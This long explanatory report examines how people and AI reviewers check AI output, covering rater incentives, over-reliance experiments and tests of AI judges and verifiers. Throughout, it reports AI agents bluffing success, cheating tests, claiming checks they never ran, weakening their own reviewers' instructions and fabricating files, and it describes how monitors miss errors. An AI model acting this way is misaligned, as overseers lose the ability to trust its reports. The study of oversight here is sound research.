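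Some raters still work against a clock. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes taking on AI training work after leaving a government job. The tasks included matching images, reviewing AI output and writing prompts. Each task had a timer, the employer calculated performance from the time taken, and the software reassigned the task if a worker ran over. In the government job, Salomons had told staff to double- and triple-check even a swimming-pool schedule. This is one person's experience, but it shows how an employer can discourage checking without telling anyone to skip it.

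Better-paid work can allow much more time. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people were writing questions that users might ask, ideal answers to them, and detailed lists of what makes an answer good. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. AI companies buy such lists for work such as financial analysis, because no program can test its quality the way one can test whether code runs.

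These lists move the work of checking from each answer to the standard for judging it. An expert with several hours can think far more carefully about what might go wrong than a rater with three minutes. But an omission can affect every answer graded by the list. If the list has no item on whether the figures in an analysis are real, everyone who uses it may ignore invented figures.

### Pay and the reasons to hurry

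Pay varies widely. *Google Contractors Get a Raise* gives older figures of around $10 an hour for much of the data company Appen's American workforce, and $1.32 to $2 an hour for workers in Kenya who rated ChatGPT's output. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that Google's contractor GlobalLogic first paid its full-time "super raters", who included writers and teachers, $28 to $32 an hour, then hired new ones at $18 to $22. The job board *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from AITraining.jobs, had a median rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, lists roles in law, medicine and finance at $24 to $300 an hour.

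Advertised rates can overstate what people earn. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and an advocacy group, lists unpaid training and waiting for work among the problems American data workers face, along with time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics. Hours can also be irregular. Uber told contractors training Google's AI to expect 20 to 40 hours a week, but some had weeks with none, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber Google AI Training Contractors Tell of Long Hours*.

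Higher pay doesn't by itself give raters a reason to check. Suppose a rater earns $1 per task and can finish one every three minutes without checking, or $20 an hour. Checking adds seven minutes, which costs the rater $2.33 in lost earnings. If 1 answer in 5 contains an error and checking finds 90% of errors, the rule for a single reviewer implies that checking is worthwhile only if each missed error costs the rater more than about $13. An employer who re-examines 2% of ratings, and spots every missed error among them, would have to set the penalty for each one above about $650, or more than 32 hours' pay. Doubling the rate per task doubles both the cost of checking and the penalty required.

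Losing a place on a project could easily cost a rater that much. Whether this threat encourages checking depends on what the employer measures. If raters can lose work for being slow but their errors are rarely caught, they have a strong reason to hurry.

### Ratings made with a model's help

Some workers use a language model to do the task. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had paid online workers to write free-text responses. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed responses that seemed to come from a language model. Among researchers with more than five years' experience of such studies, 60% had. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of these workers used language models to produce text, and a later study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended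 questions.

The researchers' most common clues to AI use were a writing style typical of AI and suspiciously fast completion. Both are unreliable, since a fluent person can write like a chatbot and someone using AI can wait before submitting. Most of the 44 researchers had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions such as warnings and attention checks. When they found AI-generated responses, 57% excluded them, but 14% kept them without special treatment. Nine people who answered the survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

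These were mostly academic studies, so the figures may not apply to raters at AI companies, some of whom work under monitoring software. But the clues researchers relied on would be much weaker for ratings, because a worker who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on its choice produces no text whose style could be examined.

Employers may also provide the model's answer themselves, hoping that people will correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 online workers who labelled text for subjective qualities. Some saw labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but did make them more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. Grading models against these labels made the models appear much better, raising the F1 score by as much as 0.56 on some labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how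 many cases a model finds with how many of its guesses are right.

Accepting a suggestion on a subjective question isn't necessarily a mistake, and some of the workers may have been persuaded. They were no faster, so they may well have read the text as carefully as everyone else. But labels that people made after seeing the model's suggestion are poor evidence that they independently agree with it.

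### Experiments that change the cost of checking

The theory of a single reviewer predicts that people check more when checking takes less effort or when they lose more by missing an error. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They could check a suggested exit by tracing the path, which takes more effort in a larger maze. How often they accepted wrong suggestions depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money they could earn. Explanations helped when they made checking the suggestion easier than solving the maze.

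This explains why other experiments have found explanations useless or harmful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people who use AI advice to get something done. Links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Readers can quickly check an answer against a source, but an explanation alone may just make the answer feel complete.

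Si and colleagues show how large this effect can be. For some participants, they replaced the Wikipedia passages with a paragraph in which ChatGPT judged the claim and explained its judgment.

| What participants saw | Minutes per claim | Correct overall | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | not given | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 2.53 | 73% | 79% | 54% |
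| ChatGPT's explanation | 1.01 | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Checking claims with ChatGPT's explanations took 60% less time than checking them with passages and was no less accurate overall, so a busy person could reasonably prefer the explanations. But overall accuracy held up because ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. Compared with passages, explanations raised accuracy by 8 percentage points where ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 where it was wrong. On these figures, people do better with passages once ChatGPT is wrong about more than 30% of claims. People also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they weren't noticing which ones needed a closer look.

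Si and colleagues tried showing people arguments for both sides, or the explanation together with the passages. Both reduced people's trust in wrong explanations, but neither led to better decisions than the passages alone. The experiment had only 16 people in each group and used a model from 2023. Newer models make fewer errors of this kind, so trusting them is more reasonable on average, but that doesn't help readers when the models are wrong.

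General warnings that an AI can make mistakes have weak and mixed effects, according to Blanchard and colleagues. The theory would predict this, because such warnings don't make checking easier or indicate which answers to doubt. They point out that nearly all of these studies measured whether people accepted an answer, and few recorded whether anyone tried to check it. A fall in accepted errors could therefore mean that people checked more, checked better, or trusted the AI less.

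### How users decide what to check

Users describe making roughly this trade-off when they decide whether to check an AI's output. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, eight of them students, for *Looks Fine to Me*. The users said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short, the task bored them or the AI had done well before. One said they would not directly use an AI's output for a high-value task. Another checked a system's work at first but stopped once it seemed reliable.

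Much of this is sensible, but one participant said that when very busy, they might not notice that they had stopped thinking about the output. Several participants realised this only when something went visibly wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people with limited time and attention may fall back on a model's output when a task demands more than they can process. An observer can't tell from the behaviour alone whether someone skipped a check because it wasn't worth making or because they never considered it.

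The same researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the compulsory automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

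Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there were results, or 39%. The other 43 got through for the following reasons.

| What happened | Defects |
|---|---|
| The participant made no check beyond the compulsory one | 6 |
| They checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the example | 23 |
| They looked for a different problem | 5 |
| Their check exposed the defect, but they didn't recognise it | 5 |
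| They recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Participants did something extra to check the code on 65 of the 71 tasks (92%), but most of the missed defects got through because nobody ran a test that could have revealed them. Getting participants to run the example again on the other six tasks would have achieved little. Participants wore recording glasses and knew they were in a study, so they probably checked more than they would at work, although one said the tasks felt unimportant and didn't seem to justify more effort.

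Participants also usually didn't realize when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After three tasks, the researchers showed them their results, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks on the same share of tasks as before, so the improvement came from better checks. Practice or a suspicion that the tasks contained traps, rather than seeing their results, could explain why their checks improved.

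A visible failure may have helped too, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its automatic checks, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the difference may not appear in a larger study.

Scientists who use AI to write code report similar checks. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed descriptions of a recent task from 506 respondents to a mid-2025 survey, most of them at American universities.

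| How they judged the AI's code | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Ran it | 52.8% |
| Looked at its output | 22.5% |
| Read it | 19.4% |
| Looked at a graph it produced | 16.2% |
| Used a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |

Running code takes seconds and reveals a crash, but a program that wrongly ignores refunds will still run. The survey figures probably understate how much people checked, because respondents wrote short answers and the researchers counted only the methods respondents explicitly mentioned. For example, someone who mentioned only looking at a graph must also have run the code. Low rates of formal testing were also common in science before AI, often for good reasons, since researchers write many scripts to explore data once and then discard them. Skipping tests is harder to justify when the code produces results for a published paper. Respondents'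 confidence in their judgment wasn't reliably associated with the methods they reported, but was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves.

### When bluffing pays

A simple case shows how careless rating affects training. Suppose a model has failed a task. It can admit this and earn nothing, or bluff by presenting a wrong answer as a success. Raters check 20% of answers and detect 90% of the bluffs they check, so they catch 18% of bluffs. A bluff that nobody catches earns a reward of 1, and one that a rater catches costs a penalty F. On average, a bluff earns

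0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × F

which is zero when F is about 4.6. With any smaller penalty, bluffing pays, and training that increases the average reward will tend to make the model bluff more. This is the condition from the inspection game, except that the check rate is now fixed.

The required penalty depends on how raters score an honest admission of failure. If they give it half the reward of a success, the penalty need only be about 1.8. If they dislike admissions enough to deduct half that reward for each one, the penalty rises to 7.3. Rewarding these admissions is therefore an alternative to harsher punishment, and it requires no extra checking.

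Training on comparisons makes this harder. A rater who compares a bluff with an honest admission records only which is better, not that a caught bluff was five times as bad. Suppose raters always prefer the admission when they catch the bluff, and the bluff when they don't. The bluff then wins 82% of comparisons, and a reward model that can't distinguish the two cases learns to score it higher. The admission scores higher only if raters catch more than half of bluffs, which requires checking at least 56% of comparisons if checks detect 90% of bluffs.

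In principle, then, developers can deter bluffing with only a few random checks if the penalty is large enough, but the model must not be able to learn what raters check. Suppose raters always check arithmetic, never open a cited source, and 20% of bluffs concern arithmetic. The overall check rate is still 20%, but raters catch almost every bluff about arithmetic and none about sources. No penalty would deter false citations, because raters would never impose it. Training would remove the false arithmetic and leave the false citations, or produce more of them. This can happen even if the model knows nothing about its raters, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward.

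Large penalties also discourage a model from giving answers it is unsure of, because it is penalised if an answer is wrong and a rater notices. With a penalty of 10, a model scores better by answering than by admitting failure only if the answer has at least a roughly even chance of being right. Users would then lose many answers that would have been useful with a warning attached.

### Errors that get past reviewers

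These calculations describe an idealised learner, but experiments have produced a similar result. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with rewards that stood in for human approval. People then had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. They accepted wrong answers more often after the models were trained than before, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems. The training hadn't made the models better at the tasks. The people were trying to judge correctly, so the result shows a fall in the detection rate rather than the check rate.

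More capable models still bluff in some tests. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own reports on two models from earlier in 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples. Researchers designed these tasks to tempt the models, so the rates don't show how often users meet such behaviour. They also don't show that careless raters caused it, since a model can learn to cheat from automatic tests with gaps in them.

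Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are concerned with plans to have AI systems do alignment research. They argue that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice, so the mistakes that remain are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

This can happen even while a model improves. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 100 errors, of which a careful reviewer would notice 90. If training removes 81 of those 90 errors and none of the other 10, 19 remain, and the reviewer would notice only 9 of them. The number of errors has fallen by 81%, but the detection rate has also fallen, from 90% to 47%. A reviewer who still assumed a 90% detection rate would find 9 errors and conclude that about one was left, when there were 10.

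Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI-written research that has passed human review could contain more errors than comparable human work. One reason is that AI systems may make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers won't think to look for them. In their example, an AI designs a test of whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals and puts "scheming" in the file name, which could reveal the test's purpose to that model. A reviewer could correct this in seconds but might never look at the file name. AI systems can also produce so much research that reviewers feel pressure to hurry.

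This stronger claim is a prediction, because nobody has compared the errors left after review in large bodies of AI and human research. Wen and colleagues showed that training can make errors harder to catch on short tasks. Bowkis and colleagues also focus on questions where human judgment is systematically wrong. More checking would not help much with these questions, so they want better ways to train and supervise models on them.

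### Approvals that become training data

Everyday users can become raters without meaning to. Developers often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop. Tired users approve plans without reading them closely, especially if the plans sound fluent and confident. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Later users are then less likely to look closely, and their approvals also feed into training.

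Such data could be very misleading. A developer who had treated each click in Anthropic's tester study as a judgment would have labelled 86% of the dangerous commands acceptable. Data from a few careful users wouldn't correct those labels unless the developer knew whose approvals to trust.

Researchers have evidence for parts of the loop, including the testers' falling refusal rate. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, people took fluent writing and the presence of citations as signs of accuracy, and preferred models that agreed with them too readily. Other research found agents that concealed failures from users, for example by making up files. Mitchell and colleagues present the whole loop, in which approvals from inattentive users train a model that later users oversee less well, as a potential problem, and nobody has yet shown that it happens.

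A developer can avoid the loop by not training on raw approvals, or by comparing them with a later measure of the work's quality, such as whether the user had to undo it. Researchers could test the prediction by training one copy of a model on hurried approvals and another on careful ones, then seeing whether new reviewers miss more errors in the first copy's work.

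## Tests of AI reviewers

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired or bored. The classifier that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study did as well late in a session as at the start. Each check is also quick and cheap. One of the verifiers described below took about 30 seconds and cost about 21 cents per case. Software can call an AI reviewer on every output, whereas people who are required to review everything often sign off without checking.

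This might seem to solve the problem of the check rate. But a model can return a verdict without examining the evidence, much as a person can click "approve" without reading. When an error gets past an AI reviewer, one of four things has gone wrong:

- Nobody attempted a check.
- An agent claimed to have made a check that it never ran.
- The reviewer relied on a signal that someone supplied, such as a database entry, instead of evidence it could have examined.
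- The reviewer made a real check and missed the error.

A missed error lowers the detection rate only if the reviewer really checked the output. Otherwise, the actual check rate is lower than the logged rate.

### Agents that don't check their own work

Coding agents can often test what they have written in seconds. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, measured how often agents built on seven models did so on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks carried out by typing commands. Depending on the model, agents ran a recognisable check after 6.2% to 13.6% of their editing turns, before editing again or stopping. These agents were checking their own work, so these rates don't show how often independent reviewers check.

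The figures also make the agents look more careless than they were. Including checks made in the same turn as the edit raises the range to 7.3–16.5%. And a programmer who changes six files to add one feature may sensibly test it once at the end, which would count as checking one edit in six, or 17%.

The researchers then had software remind the agents to check after each edit. When the reminder looked like a message from the user, agents ran a recognisable check within two turns 58–72% of the time. The share of tasks solved rose by 5.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench but fell by 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Some agents checked the wrong thing, like the Python programmers who reran the example and never tested a refund. One confirmed that a document compiled but overlooked word changes that the task didn't allow. Another confirmed that its faster database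 query gave the right output but missed the speed requirement.

Refusing to let an agent finish on its first attempt had more effect. The three versions of this rule raised the share of tasks solved by 2 to 6 percentage points on both benchmarks, but also increased costs by 48–76%.

### What a narrow instruction leaves out

A reviewer may check only what its instructions mention. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of scans that each contained a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening problem, such as a collapsed lung. Four models mentioned the dangerous problem almost every time when asked for all significant findings. When asked instead for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the problem in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

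The models had good reason to omit other findings when a stricter prompt told them to report only the nodule, which they all did. They otherwise had little reason to leave out a collapsed lung, since a doctor who asks about a nodule would still want to hear about it. People make similar omissions. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla inserted into the scan.

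The size of the effect varied widely between models, and one leading model reliably reported the dangers. Most of the models tested are now old. In a smaller test of 24 cases, a separate model given an open-ended question reported every finding that the narrow instruction had suppressed.

But open-ended questions have the opposite weakness. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, describes one researcher's experience of running Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. In these projects, AI reviewers were much less likely to miss another agent's cheating when they were told to look for it and what kind to expect. A designer may therefore want two reviews, one to check for a list of known faults and one to look for anything else that is wrong.

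### Checks that agents only claim to have made

The same researcher gave agents a checklist to complete before they finished. Software let an agent stop only after it printed a sentence saying it had completed the whole list. Agents sometimes printed the sentence without doing the work. Like the banks' affidavits, the required sentence stated that someone had checked, and writing such a statement is easier than checking.

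Agents could also start their own reviewers, separate copies of a model with instructions to examine the work. Sometimes the agents wrote instructions that made the reviews much less critical. The researcher tentatively attributes this to a habit of downplaying problems that the models learned in training. Even reviewers with reasonable instructions sometimes trusted the agents' write-ups too much and concluded that unfinished work was complete. This occasionally happened even when a reviewer had instructions to look for exactly the kind of cheating that had occurred. Reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because attempts that involved cheating looked better but achieved less.

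In each of these cases, a log would show that a review took place. An organisation can prevent some of these problems by writing the reviewer's instructions itself instead of letting the agent under review write them. Telling reviewers not to trust existing descriptions of the work also helped, and gave the researcher a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases.

Redwood Research's account is good evidence that agents claim checks they haven't made, but it gives no rates. Its researcher chose unusually hard tasks, on which these failures were more likely, and it was often unclear whether an agent had misrepresented its work or misunderstood the task. The researcher estimated about a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a taxonomy from 2025, also lists missing or incomplete verification among the ways that systems of several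 agents go wrong.

### Judges that trust an incomplete record

Researchers have better measurements of how AI reviewers defer to information they are given. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* with LLM judges, language models that grade or approve the output of another model or a person. The judges had to notice when an answer cited an outdated document.

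The documents were RFCs, the internet's technical standards. A new RFC sometimes replaces an old one, and the publisher keeps an index of these replacements. The researchers chose 48 replacements and, for each, wrote an answer that cited the old document. The judge saw the question, the answer, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that announced the replacement, so the judge had to infer the replacement by comparing the two documents.

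In some runs, the judge also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half of the 48 entries at random, so for 24 answers the line wrongly listed the old document as still in force. They counted a catch only if the judge said the document had been replaced. To measure false alarms, they added 48 correct answers, each citing an old RFC that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

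| Judge | Caught, texts only (of 24) | Caught, with incomplete record | Caught, with record and warning | False alarms, texts only (of 48) | False alarms, with incomplete record | False alarms, with record and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

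Every judge caught fewer outdated citations with the incomplete record than without it, and none caught any that it had missed without the record. The researchers repeated the test with a second random set of deletions, half of which were the same as in the first. In the repeat, Gemini's catches fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to 0.

With a complete record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, but so would a short program that looked up each document in the record. With half of the entries missing, the program would catch 24. Gemini caught 25 and Gemma 23, so these two added almost nothing to the record they were supposed to supplement, which an evaluation using only a complete record would not have shown.

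It is hard to say whether the judges compared the documents and deferred to the record or never compared them. Of the 77 outdated citations they missed, they approved 75 without objection. The researchers then gave them the option to report that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini used it in 14 of the 24 cases, so it could often detect the conflict, although offering the option may have prompted it to look. GPT-5.5 used it twice, Gemma three times and Claude never.

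Trusting the record was defensible, because nothing in the judges' instructions suggested that it was incomplete, and following it removed most of their false alarms. But the loss persisted when the line read only "no replacement recorded", which was true. With that wording, Gemini caught 6, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude caught 11 and Gemma caught none.

Warning the judges that the record might omit replacements brought three of them back to about the level they reached with the texts alone. Claude's recovery was too small to rule out chance after statistical correction. False alarms also returned. The record was right about all 48 updated documents, so a judge that weighed both sources case by case would have had no reason to start flagging them. The warning seems to have made the judges switch from relying on the record to relying on the texts.

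How useful the warning is depends on how many citations are outdated. With it, GPT-5.5 caught 14 more of the 24 outdated citations and wrongly flagged 8 more of the 48 valid ones. At the same rates, in a collection of 1,000 similar citations with 50 outdated and missing from the record, it would catch about 29 more outdated citations and wrongly flag about 158 more valid ones. Some of these false alarms would be reasonable, since several updates in the test introduced a new version of a protocol that a reader might prefer to cite.

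Other experiments that Shah and colleagues review mostly had similar results. AI judges that saw earlier scores moved towards them even when told to ignore them, and AI code auditors found fewer faults after receiving false assurances. But judges given a wrong reference answer often ignored it, so models don't defer to everything they are shown.

### When the evidence never reaches the reviewer

A reviewer can also approve an error because it lacks the relevant fact. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied an AI research assistant for a historical archive at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The archive had 4,772 documents dated 1920, but one search tool returned at most 20, under the text "Found 20 document(s)". A reviewer that sees only this text has no reason to reject an answer that the archive holds exactly 20 documents from that year.

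Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on three kinds of misleading tool output and showed them to three AI verifiers. All three accepted every answer, but they rejected every one when the tool's output stated its limits. Clearer wording made little difference to a fourth kind of error, in which an agent confuses the archive's two numbering systems. The verifiers each judged ten answers with this error and accepted them 18 out of 30 times with the original wording and 14 out of 30 times with the clearer wording.

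These verifiers were told to decide whether the tool's output supported the answer, and it did. They hadn't neglected a check, as the judges with both RFCs in front of them had. Jeffries also tested verifiers that received the missing facts, using 46 false answers that agents had actually written.

| Question to the verifier | False answers accepted, tool output only | False answers accepted, with the missing facts |
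|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The verifiers needed both the facts and the right question. A company that reported only how often its verifier approved answers could not tell if both were missing.

### Evidence files with visible faults

In another test, the faults were easy to see. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) describes a system in which several AI agents each configure part of a computer network. When they finish, trusted software collects readings from the network's routers and applies fixed rules to them. An AI verifier then reads the evidence file and must also approve it before the job counts as complete.

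For a test reported in September 2026, researchers made four faulty versions of the files from each of six successful jobs. One version contained an out-of-date reading, and another attributed a reading to a command that wasn't part of the required evidence. In the third, a later reading contradicted an earlier one, and the fourth presented a summary as raw output from a router. All 24 faulty versions passed the system's existing rules, which didn't cover these faults.

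Two AI verifiers, both based on OpenAI models, judged each of 30 files three times. Six files were sound and 24 were faulty, and both verifiers accepted every file every time. A simple rule-based checker accepted all the sound files and rejected all the faulty ones.

The comparison favoured the checker, because the researchers had written it for exactly those four faults and it would have missed any others. The files also came from jobs that had succeeded, so a verifier that approved one had accepted bad evidence but not necessarily a broken network. We can't tell whether the verifiers compared the readings and missed the faults or didn't compare them at all, but asking three times didn't help.

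In a separate experiment, the system's fixed rules rejected all 27 files whose readings were out of date, swapped or from the wrong router, and adding the AI verifier changed none of the decisions. The researchers conclude that rules should handle faults that people can define precisely, and say that the benefit of their AI verifier remains unproven. Using rules for these faults is sensible because once someone has written a rule, a program can apply it to every file, and the check rate no longer depends on what a reviewer decides to look at.

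### Verifiers that run the work

AI reviewers do better when the system around them makes them test the work themselves. In experiments by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, the most cost-effective design had a separate, cheaper model, called a critic, review the work. The critic started without the author's conversation, though in some versions it could read a record of the author's actions. It could run its own tests in the author's working environment but couldn't change the work, and it sent its findings back for repair.

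Across four versions of this design, the share of tasks solved rose by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Costs, including the repairs, rose by 13–25% on Terminal-Bench and 0–4% on SWE-bench Verified. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern for a log file, tested it and declared it finished. The critic tried the pattern on a line in which the date came before the network address and found that it missed the line. The agent then fixed the pattern. In another task, the critic confirmed a real defect, but the agent ran out of time before repairing it.

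Critics after the first brought smaller improvements. On Terminal-Bench, adding one critic raised the share of tasks solved from 56.8% to 62.7%, and using four raised it to 65.8% at a third more total cost.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, go further and require evidence for each verdict. One part of their system works out what the task requires without seeing the agent's account of its work. Other parts choose tests, run them, and review whether the results settle the question. The system saves the results so that others can repeat the tests. If it can't run a reliable test, it must report the claim as not verified.

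One test compared the evidence-based method with a verifier that reads the transcript of an attempt and scores it. Both used the same model to choose from five attempts at each of 36 tasks, where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The scoring method picked a successful attempt for 24 tasks, and the evidence-based method did so for 30. The scores were hard to use because 77% fell between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

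The system also helped an agent while it worked.

| Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 12 advanced mathematics problems | 8 | 11 |
| 87 Terminal-Bench tasks | 63 | 73 |
| 50 cybersecurity tasks | 37 | 45 |

The agent took about ten times as long with the verifier attached. Some of the gain may have come from the extra work alone, because on the first two kinds of task the system sent the agent back if it tried to stop too early. Sun and colleagues did not give the unaided agent the same amount of computing to measure this effect.

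The verifier's six failures in the comparison of attempts show that evidence doesn't guarantee a correct judgment. In two tasks, the verifier relied on files that the agent had produced. In two others, it rejected the only correct attempt because it read a requirement too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive test.

The system did find a fault that the benchmark's own tests had missed, in a program for a standard matrix calculation. After trying 4,083 matrices, it found one for which the program's answer broke the task's stated rule. The agent that wrote the program had seen a similar failure in its own testing and delivered the program anyway. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfied the test instead of the task, though it could also have been carelessness.

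### How much the evidence helps

Giving a reviewer more material to read isn't enough. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, by Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), describes Sauron, a verifier from the AI data company Scale AI. Sauron can look up the files an agent leaves behind and the log of the agent's actions. When one part of the system makes a claim, such as that the agent consulted a certain bank account, a separate part checks the source and rejects the claim if the source doesn't support it.

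The researchers planted 637 faults in logs of an AI personal assistant's work and paired each with a clean version. They compared Sauron with existing verifiers, including two that normally can't see the log but received all of it for this test.

| Verifier | Planted faults caught | Clean versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, with the full log | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, with the full log | 74% | 7% |
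| Gandalf, normal settings | 52% | 43% |

In further tests, Sauron's F1 score (which combines errors found with false alarms) fell by 0.15 from 0.96 when it had no access to the log. When it didn't check claims against their sources, the score fell by only 0.03, and the cost fell by 40%. That saving might be worthwhile for routine work, but less so in training, where a model can learn to exploit a judge that accepts its reports without checking them.

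Scale AI tested its own product, mostly on its own data, and planted faults can be easier to spot than natural ones. On a public collection of real agent errors, Sauron scored well below 97%. It correctly located 73% of the errors in one set and 43% in another, and identified both the location and the type for 44% and 10%, respectively. It still did better than the alternatives, and naming an error's type is harder than noticing that something is wrong.

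Even a 2% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a verifier examines 10,000 outputs, of which 1 in 200 is faulty. It would catch about 48 of the 50 faulty outputs and wrongly flag 199 others, so about four in five of its alarms would be false. Someone has to decide what to do with each alarm, and people may stop checking carefully if they keep finding nothing wrong.

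### Code review at OpenAI

OpenAI built an AI code reviewer with this problem in mind. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by late 2025 the system was reviewing every pull request inside the company and more than 100,000 a day from outside. It can read the whole code base and run code, which helped it catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms than a version that saw only the changed lines.

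The team deliberately let the reviewer miss some errors so that its comments would more often be right, because they expected developers to bypass a noisy tool. They wanted it to comment only when

P(correct) × cost saved > cost of human verification + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

This applies the decision rule for a single reviewer to the person who reads the comment. Suppose a comment takes $20 worth of time to verify, saves $200 if it is right, and wastes a further $30 if it is wrong. The comment is worth making if it has more than about a 22% chance of being right.

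Verifying a comment can take effort. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) described thinking several times that the reviewer was wrong, then finding after an hour's investigation that it was right. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, so they were reading many of them. OpenAI also saw fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, although it gave no figure. Neither result measures what share of errors the reviewer catches, because nobody knows how many it missed.

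Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because a team may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz said in the talk that people had already begun to rely on the AI review as their check, though OpenAI's indirect measures did not yet suggest a large problem. Outside OpenAI, Duma and colleagues found that AI systems were the only reviewers of 58.8% of the AI-written pull requests on GitHub that had any recorded review.

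When a company adds an AI reviewer, its human reviewers can become somewhat less careful without making the code less safe. Suppose people catch 70% of errors on their own, and the AI catches 50%. If people stay as careful and still catch 70% of the errors the AI misses, the two together catch 85%. If people become less careful and catch only 40% of what the AI misses, the total is back to 70%. If they stop reviewing altogether, the total falls to 50%, which is lower than before the company added the AI.

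The errors an AI reviewer misses may be harder for people to find, as with the errors that survive training. So a manager who sees human reviewers finding fewer errors cannot tell from this alone whether they have stopped looking.

### Errors that author and reviewer share

An AI reviewer is less useful if it misses the same errors that the author does. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of errors on their own. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both, but if the second misses three-quarters of the errors that the first missed, 15% get through.

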